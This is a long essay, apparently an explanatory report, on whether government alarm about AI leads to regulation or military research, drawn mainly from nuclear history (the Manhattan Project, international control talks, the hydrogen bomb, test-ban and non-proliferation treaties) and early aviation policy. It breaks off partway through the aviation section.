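# Does government alarm about AI lead to regulation or to military research? The historical precedents and the record so far

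## What does it mean for a government to be alarmed, and what can it do?

Several times since the 1930s, governments have concluded that a new technology could decide the balance of power between states. They have limited some of these technologies by law or treaty, spent heavily on military versions of others, and often done both with the same one. Officials now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which AI companies can choose to let federal agencies examine models with advanced hacking abilities before other partners get them. Three days later, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

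### Two kinds of alarm

Hazard alarm is the fear that a technology is dangerous whoever holds it. Rival alarm is the fear that an adversary will get it first or use it better. As a rough test, a fear is rival alarm if it would go away once one's own country had the only copy of the technology and no one could steal it.

The same news, correctly understood, can raise alarm about accidents and alarm about rivals. Suppose a company announces a model that can find the weak points in a power grid's control software in an afternoon. An official in the energy ministry worries that a careless employee, or the model following an instruction incorrectly, could cut off a region's electricity. She wants such models tested before anyone releases them. A colleague in the defence ministry reads the same announcement and assumes that a hostile state will have the same ability within a year. He wants his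 own side to have it first, so he sees a testing requirement as a delay.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a race between the United States and China: one country may overtake the other, the race may set off a war, or people may lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Rival alarm is about the first danger, and the third is an almost pure hazard. War fits neither category well, because the danger comes from the competition. The risk of war would give a government reason to slow down even if it completely trusted its own AI.

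In practice, one alarm can weaken the response to the other. Trump called off a signing ceremony for an earlier draft of his June order because, as PBS reported, he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Officials are rarely all alarmed at once, so it is best to say "the government was alarmed" only when people with the power to spend money or make rules recorded their fear and acted on it. A recommendation alone does not meet this standard. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks. (The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.) The call is good evidence that the commissioners were alarmed about a rival, but much weaker evidence that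 the government as a whole was.

Officials also may not mean what they say. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), government officials and AI firms use the story of an arms race strategically, to argue against regulation at home. That seems true of at least some of them, so speeches are a poor guide to how alarmed officials are. Budgets and statutes are better evidence, though officials can have more than one reason for those too.

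### The responses

Doing nothing is the easiest response, and the best one if the alarm is false. A government can accept voluntary commitments, which are promises that companies can break without legal penalty. It can also regulate, which means imposing binding domestic rules, backed by legal penalties, on those who develop or use the technology.

Other responses are aimed abroad. Export controls forbid the sale or transfer of a technology to foreigners, to keep it from rivals. The United States has applied them to high-end AI chips for more than a dozen countries, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Arms control is an agreement between states to limit weapons, or how they test, deploy or use them. A government can impose export controls without its rival's consent, which an arms control agreement requires.

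A government can also respond through the military, in three main ways. It can buy what industry already makes and adapt it for its forces. It can fund and direct military research year after year, in government laboratories or through contractors, without any sense of emergency. At the far end, it can run a crash programme, a state project with exceptional money and priority that aims to reach one technical goal quickly. For AI, it would be a mistake to treat all three as the same "militarisation", because an army that pays for access to a commercial model is a customer that has not taken over the research, and the company may go on setting the direction.

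Limits are only loosely tied to alarm about hazards, and military money to alarm about rivals. An export control limits how a technology spreads, but its usual purpose is to keep a rival behind. Military money can also fund work on reducing hazards. For example, one paragraph of NSPM-11 directs agencies to give priority to research on making AI reliable and controllable.

A government can combine several responses. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes an American policy in 2023 that combined an executive order on AI safety, export controls on the hardware for training advanced models, and diplomacy about responsible military use. People outside government have also proposed combinations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips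 for Peace" plan, combines regulation, an international agreement and export control. A group of states would regulate frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) at home, share the benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out.

Whether alarm leads to regulation or military research is often a question of order and proportion. Two governments might both end up with an arsenal and a treaty, but one might have negotiated the treaty before it built any weapons, while the other spent twenty years building several thousand before it signed. These are very different responses to alarm, and a list of each government's policies would not show the difference.

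### What makes restraint difficult

Some of the difficulty comes from the technologies themselves, which have both useful and dangerous applications. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the EAR are the US export rules), defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. A nuclear reactor, for example, can generate electricity or produce plutonium for weapons. Limits on dangerous uses therefore tend to restrict useful ones too, and people who want the useful ones will lobby against the limits. AI is an extreme case. Hatz reports that critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons stress that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has applications across the whole economy.

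The security dilemma between states adds to the difficulty. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, and they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he contrasts such measures with a householder's window bars, which need worry only burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size also threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended.

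Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, in which case both would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. He recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

Two games help show when fear alone is enough to prevent restraint. In the Stag Hunt, each side ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as mutual restraint, arming alone, an arms race, and showing restraint alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first two are swapped, so each side most prefers to arm alone. Jervis gives only the rankings, but the choice also depends on how much each outcome is worth. For illustration, the Stag Hunt outcomes could be worth 4, 3, 2 and 0 to a state that thinks its rival will show restraint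 with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice if *p* is above two thirds.

Now suppose that being caught behind would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0. The state then needs to be more than 92% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, even though it still likes mutual restraint best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma (the original values with the 4 and the 3 swapped), no amount of confidence makes restraint the better choice in a single round. Restraint would require some other change, such as the prospect of many more rounds.

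Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it were caught behind. That harm was central to the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, or "super". Opponents believed the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Writers on AI disagree in a similar way. Rendall and colleagues cite some who think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and also the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from an opponent with superintelligence. Nobody can test these views in advance. Jervis points out that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may be quite different from how vulnerable they are.

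Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and it affects the *p* in the sum above. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives it three purposes: to detect cheating, to deter it, and to let honest parties show that they are honest. Verification must be quick, but it need not be perfect, since a would-be cheat can never be certain of escaping notice. Detecting cheating early enough for the others to respond also limits the harm from having trusted the wrong partner, so good verification reduces the −10 too. Verification is intrusive for both sides, because a state that wants to look inside its rival's facilities must usually open its own to the same degree. Inspectors can also do little about a government that does not mind being caught.

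Dual-use technology is harder to inspect because finding the equipment does not reveal what its owners do with it. Vermeer observes that efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, whereas the end products of AI development are digital. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring the hardware, particularly any use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Inspectors would need to confirm that owners use those chips for the work they declare, and that no undeclared data centres exist. The methods Baker and colleagues examine include security features inside the chips, devices attached from outside, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but the technical ones will probably be possible to evade until researchers make substantial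 progress. A rule that caps the computation behind a model may also miss the danger, even if inspectors can check it perfectly.

### Comparing one case with another

Atomic bombs, rockets, computers and germs have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same five questions about each: what alarmed the government, how soon a military programme began, how soon a binding limit followed, how much the government spent, and whether the limit held.

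The trigger is worth recording because it usually shows which alarm came first. A laboratory accident raises a different alarm from a rival's successful test. The trigger is also the starting point for the two questions about time, so it has to be chosen carefully. Scientists often see a danger years before ministers do, so a government looks slower if we count from the scientists' first warning than if we count from the first cabinet paper.

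"Binding" excludes promises, as well as treaties that states have signed but that are not yet in force, like the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Export controls are binding, but they need a separate entry for two reasons. Governments can impose them quickly because no rival has to agree, and a government that had only denied a technology to its enemies would otherwise seem cautious.

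Spending is the best single measure of proportion and also the easiest to get wrong. Budgets may be secret, prices change over decades, and a sum that strained one government's finances may be minor for another. AI spending is also harder to interpret because private companies pay for most of the development. A modest military budget might mean that officials are not very alarmed, or only that companies have already paid for what the officials want.

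Judging whether a limit held requires asking both whether the parties kept to it and whether what people had feared then happened. Vermeer defines a failure of governance as an outcome widely seen as bad that results from a breach of existing controls. A clear example is the birth of gene-edited babies in China, which a scientist announced in 2018 and which broke the health and science ministries' rules. But this definition misses useless rules that nobody breaks, since a limit on the wrong thing can go unbroken for fifty years.

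## Why did alarm about the atom lead to bombs first and limits later?

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons. Fission releases a great deal of energy, and within seven years the United States had used it to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted no worldwide limit on nuclear testing until 1963, when they had about 30,000 nuclear weapons between them. A few physicists had wanted to control the bomb before anyone knew how to build one, so ignorance cannot explain the delay.

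### The physicists' attempt at secrecy

In 1933, the year he fled Germany, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and releases two or more neutrons that hit other nuclei. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Senior British physicists disliked secrecy in science on principle. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind.

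The discovery of fission made the idea plausible. When the news reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep related work quiet, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilard meant assuming the danger was real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, about bombs that would be dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments. He feared both the weapon itself and rivals having it, but his remedy addressed only the second fear. He wanted to keep results from the dictatorships but did not suggest that anyone stop the research.

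By early April the plan to withhold papers had nearly succeeded. Columbia's physicists had asked their journal to delay their papers, a group in Washington had promised to hold back future ones, and two prominent British physicists had offered support. Joliot refused. He believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep such an unusual pact. A team that held back alone might lose the credit and funding for its work on nuclear power, so the laboratories faced a Stag Hunt like the one between states. On 22 April his team published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries then began official research programmes.

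Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite to slow them down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the result, but kept it secret after a senior colleague asked him to. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By the summer of 1940 journal editors were sending papers on uranium to a committee of physicists before printing them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official history of August 1945, stresses that this arrangement was purely voluntary. It resembled an export control more than a limit on research, since American work continued and only outsiders were kept from seeing it.

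### From a letter to a crash programme

Szilard had meanwhile failed to get money from the US Army or Navy. In July 1939, he and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Albert Einstein's summer house on Long Island to ask for help, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein warned that a single uranium bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the port and some of the land around it. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

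Einstein's requests were modest. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone, perhaps in an unofficial role, to stay in touch with the physicists, keep government departments informed and look for uranium ore. This person could also raise money for experiments from private donors and borrow equipment from industry. Einstein did not ask for a bomb project or propose any limit on one.

The physicists got roughly what Einstein had asked for in his letter. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took him the letter on 11 October 1939, and a new Advisory Committee on Uranium met ten days later. The first money, $6,000 for materials, came in February 1940. By late April the committee's members had heard that a large part of a research institute in Berlin was working on uranium, but they still made no definite recommendation. By November 1941, Smyth reports, the government had approved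 sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in total, when a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. It is therefore misleading to date the crash programme from Einstein's letter, because officials who had heard the warning about Germany treated uranium as a minor research topic for two years.

The push came from Britain, where the government had asked a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to study the question. The committee began "with more skepticism than belief", but concluded in 1941 that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant making enough uranium-235 for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and thought Britain could have enough for one bomb before 1944.

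Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, saw a draft of the British MAUD report in July 1941, just after a disappointing report from an American committee. The Department of Energy's account, *The MAUD Report*, attributes the British report's influence to its detailed plans and the standing of the scientists behind it. That autumn Bush presented the British view to Roosevelt, who agreed to expand the work and limited discussion of policy to six people, including himself. The uranium committee heard about the reorganisation of the work just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December.

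Fear of a German bomb dated from 1939, so it cannot by itself explain a decision made in late 1941. By then, the British had also described a believable way to build a weapon that could affect the war. The war's approach to America probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much.

The army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. The project had cost $1,889,604,000 by the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. That was more than 6,000 times what the government had approved by November 1941, and about a third of what the country spent on tanks. According to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), some 80% went on the plants that made the explosive material and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

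The British estimated that a plant would cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The American plant that used the method they had recommended cost $512 million. A more accurate estimate might have stopped the project in 1941.

### Why the work continued without a German bomb

In late 1944 the project lost its original reason, the fear of a German bomb. Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific leader of Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the invading armies in search of German nuclear work. By November, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he had concluded that the German programme was stillborn. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, left when he realised that Germany was not close to a bomb. He was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons, according to *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* from the Nuclear Museum.

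The United States was still at war with Japan, and spending on the bomb project had already peaked in 1944. But officials also had a reason that would have applied in peacetime. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, argued in April that the bomb would shorten the war and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. In 1941 the MAUD Committee had likewise considered the effort worthwhile even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, because no nation would risk "being caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities". On this view, expecting some future rival is enough to justify the work.

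*Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how, as the danger from Germany faded, many of the scientists began to fear what would happen after the war. For a time, this fear gave them another reason to continue. In January 1944, Szilard urged Bush to speed up the work because he thought the public would not make the sacrifices peace required until they had seen what the bomb could do. By the summer of 1945 he had changed his mind. He signed the Franck Report, in which seven scientists warned of an inevitable arms race if the United States bombed Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited place. He then circulated a petition to President Harry Truman, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Groves and the military did all they could to keep it from reaching Truman.

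Einstein later said he would have "never lifted a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Virtual Tour*). The physicists whose alarm had helped start the programme had no authority to stop it.

### The case for international ownership

Some scientists and officials had also begun to plan for control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces these efforts from 1944 to 1951. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate before an arms race began. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". That September, Bush and his colleague James Conant advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the science but not the manufacturing details, and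 to let an international body carry out inspections.

After Hiroshima, such ideas became respectable. In December 1945, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee turned to consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, and by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. The committee and its consultants produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946.

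The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. Many of the steps towards a reactor and a bomb are the same, so if every country could mine uranium and run its own plants, inspectors would have to judge what the owners intended. Few able scientists would want a career policing others. The consultants therefore divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities, and proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run the dangerous ones, including uranium mining and the production of material that could explode. Countries could operate power stations and do research under licence.

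This made violations much easier to recognise, because a uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a breach in itself, whatever its owners said the uranium was for. The Authority would also do its own research, so that its staff understood the technology as well as anyone trying to cheat. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. In Stag Hunt terms, this would reduce the harm to a state that had trusted the wrong partner.

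The plan also had weaknesses. It relied on "denaturing", which meant adding another form of uranium or plutonium to reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants conceded that determined engineers might reverse this, and the technique never became the safeguard they had hoped for. They also left open what would happen to existing American bombs. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and could keep making bombs at first.

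Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. His version gave much of the mining and refining back to private companies. It also made a survey of Soviet uranium the first step, so the United States would learn much before it gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he wanted to protect American security and private business, and did not want to be a mere "messenger boy" for somebody else's report.

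### Why the talks failed

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days of Baruch's speech in June 1946. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months after it took effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have disarmed first, with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building bombs. Historians generally think that Moscow expected a refusal.

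The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan were nonetheless reasonable. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. Inspectors would learn where Soviet facilities were, which would help anyone who wanted to bomb them. Washington and its allies also dominated the United Nations, so Soviet officials expected the new authority to be American in practice. Even Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

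In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions were generally understood as a veto. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had slowed its weapons work during the talks.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that secrecy had already done harm on the American side. Groves controlled so much information that he could win arguments by telling opponents they did not know the facts. He usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, and secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from making their opposing case widely. Officials who expected a twenty-year monopoly saw little reason to compromise. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, five years after Bush and Conant's memorandum. Military planners also lacked information. In January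 1946 one group wrote a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but even at the end of that year the country had about seven.

Support for international control was also weaker than it looked. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought it would not stay secret for long. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 reduced support further, and by the middle of the year Truman had lost interest. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, because they thought the United States would stay ahead for decades without an agreement. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal for an agreement just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of idealistic policies look for officials who are about to leave office.

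They describe the policymaking as "muddling through". Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside his department, and Truman picked Baruch largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him. Bush complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized".

All this explains why American policy was poor, but it may not explain why the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced an agreement. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb, and Soviet leaders would probably have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a mortal threat. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, could have changed the result. They are probably right, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones,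 and nobody made Stalin a more generous offer.

Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued for at least threatening an attack. The United States had few bombs, poor intelligence about targets and a public tired of war, and Truman did not attack.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

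Congress acted faster than the diplomats. In October 1945, supporters of the War Department introduced a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. Manhattan Project scientists went to Washington to oppose it and partly succeeded. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put the field under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

The Act imposed very strict, binding rules less than seven years after Sachs had brought Einstein's letter to the White House. The AEC owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it, so private companies could not build power reactors. Information about weapons, or about making and using fissionable material, became "restricted data" as soon as it existed, even if a private citizen had thought of it. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could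 face the death penalty.

But the rules did little to reduce the number of weapons, because the Act restrained private companies and foreigners but let the government build as many bombs as it liked. The AEC also made the weapons. It ran Los Alamos and the production plants, and by law its paramount objective was the country's defence and security. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile below 20 bombs in 1947 and above 100 in 1949. The secrecy provisions also cut off Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs and now started its own programme.

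The fight over the bill may also have harmed the chances of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it took up much of the energy scientists could have used to examine the American proposal to the United Nations. The fight also drove conservatives who wanted military control at home to side with the military on diplomacy.

### The hydrogen bomb

American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test in early September 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Soviet Union had taken four years to build a bomb, not the twenty Groves had predicted. Within weeks, several scientists and officials were calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to make light nuclei fuse, and its explosive power has no obvious upper limit.

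The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. At the end of October all eight members present advised against an all-out effort, even though they thought a concerted attempt had a better than even chance of success within five years. They argued that a weapon of that size would be useful mainly for killing civilians in very large numbers, and that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. The work would also use up reactor capacity that could make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs, and the committee wanted more of those.

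The members disagreed about how firm a promise to make. Six wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb without conditions, as an example to others. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted Washington to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought that a country could not develop the weapon without testing it, and that others would probably detect a test. The pledge would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and a country that broke it would have had only a short lead over a rival with a large stock of atomic bombs.

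Supporters of the programme did not believe American restraint would influence Stalin. Lewis Strauss, a member of the AEC, and the physicist Edward Teller thought the Soviet Union would build the weapon anyway. The military chiefs argued that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable, even if nobody ever used the bomb, because it would frighten allies and embolden Moscow. Acheson, by now secretary of state, had helped write the 1946 plan for international control, but he could not see how to persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

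The AEC's members split three to two against a crash programme. Truman sent the question to Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, who, despite Lilienthal's doubts, recommended investigating whether the bomb was feasible. On 31 January 1950 they met Truman for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said there was no choice. A few days later the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos, and in March Truman ordered preparations for production.

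The decision came five months after the Soviet test. Nobody had asked Moscow whether it would hold back too. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. He may have been right, but the Fermi-Rabi proposal relied on Washington's ability to detect a test and respond, not on Stalin's goodwill. It would also have caused little delay, since the 1949 design did not work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in early 1951. The United States tested it in November 1952, in an explosion about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union exploded a comparable design in November 1955.

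### What made limits possible

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In the following years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition in which more than 9,000 scientists called for a test ban.

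Fallout was already reaching voters at home, and it made people afraid of the hazard itself, a kind of alarm that had been rare in 1946. It also let campaigners ask for something narrower than international ownership of atomic energy. They could demand that a government stop polluting the air, which it could do without giving up any weapons.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, although no binding agreement required them to. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb ever tested that October. Verification was the main obstacle to a treaty. Aircraft could collect debris from explosions in the atmosphere, and distant instruments could record their pressure waves, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early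 1963 they would accept seven visits a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered at most three.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet leaders more willing to settle. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days war seemed possible. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and President John Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. In July negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks by leaving out the hardest part, a ban on underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from outside.

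The three governments kept to the treaty, apart from disputed leaks of radioactive material from underground tests, and fallout declined. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. But the treaty did not stop the arms race. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing to win the support of the military chiefs, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty gave people who had feared radiation most of what they wanted but did very little for those who had feared larger arsenals. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it passed 31,000 warheads.

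The next limit applied mainly to other countries. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and Kennedy had warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Neither superpower wanted that, and Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, recognises the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire the weapons. In return, they may have civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

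Members without the weapons must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had existed since 1957. A government declares its nuclear material, plant operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count and measure. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved anything. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb early enough for others to respond. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Unlike the authority that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had proposed, the IAEA does not own the plants, so its inspectors face the problem raised in 1946, that a country may legally build much of what it would need for a weapon.

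After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret programme, partly at sites it had never declared. The IAEA then introduced a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, also had nuclear weapons by then, bringing the total to nine states, far fewer than Kennedy had feared. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to this, since many countries also relied on American protection or had no strong reason to want a bomb.

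Both treaties were possible partly because they let the superpowers keep their arsenals. An agreement in 1946 would have required the United States to give up its monopoly and the Soviet Union to stop trying to catch up. By the 1960s each could hope to retaliate after an attack, so a few secret tests by the other side would not have been a disaster. The two governments did not agree to limit their missile defences until the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

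Zaidi and Dafoe see several differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Additional nuclear weapons add much less strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back, and they see no comparable point at which further advances in AI would matter less. They also note that the accident risks of AI are harder to grasp. On the other hand, they think the great powers now know more about one another than they did in 1946.

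### Licences for civil reactors

Unlike weapons, civil nuclear power moved from a state monopoly to private ownership under regulation. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to American companies. A company needed a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. The AEC could inspect the plant and revoke the licence, and anyone who wilfully broke the rules could face a fine or prison.

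The same Act told the AEC to encourage the industry it was supposed to regulate. In 1956 its own safety advisers said they did not have enough information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC allowed construction anyway and at first kept the advisers' report from the public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though almost no radiation escaped. In the early 1970s public hearings revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work in a serious accident.

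Congress separated the jobs of regulating and promoting nuclear power in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which replaced the AEC with two agencies in January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor research and the production of nuclear weapons. The United States now had a nuclear regulator with no duty to promote the industry, 36 years after the discovery of fission, but it could not license the plants that made the bombs.

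## What did governments do about aircraft, missiles and space?

Governments agreed to limit bombing from the air before anyone had flown an aeroplane. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they promised not to launch explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of similar nature" for five years. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), most delegates saw little military use in such weapons. An American delegate, Captain Crozier, argued that balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might kill people who had no part in the war, without helping the attacker. He proposed the five-year term because he expected balloons to improve.

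The ban expired in September 1905, and by then France and Germany had steerable airships. When a second conference discussed renewal in August 1907, thirty states were in favour, according to the United Press Association's *The Peace Convention*, but Germany would agree only if everyone did. France and Russia refused. Without those three, 27 of the 44 states adopted a new ban, including Britain and the United States, which had almost no military aircraft. The new ban applied only to wars in which every participant had accepted it, so it has never applied to a war. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

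### Civil rules and military research in aviation

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but within a decade the United States had fallen behind Europe. In 1914, two American investigators who had toured European laboratories reported a wide gap, according to the Defense Media Network. War broke out in Europe that summer, and on 3 March 1915 Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in a rider to a naval spending bill.

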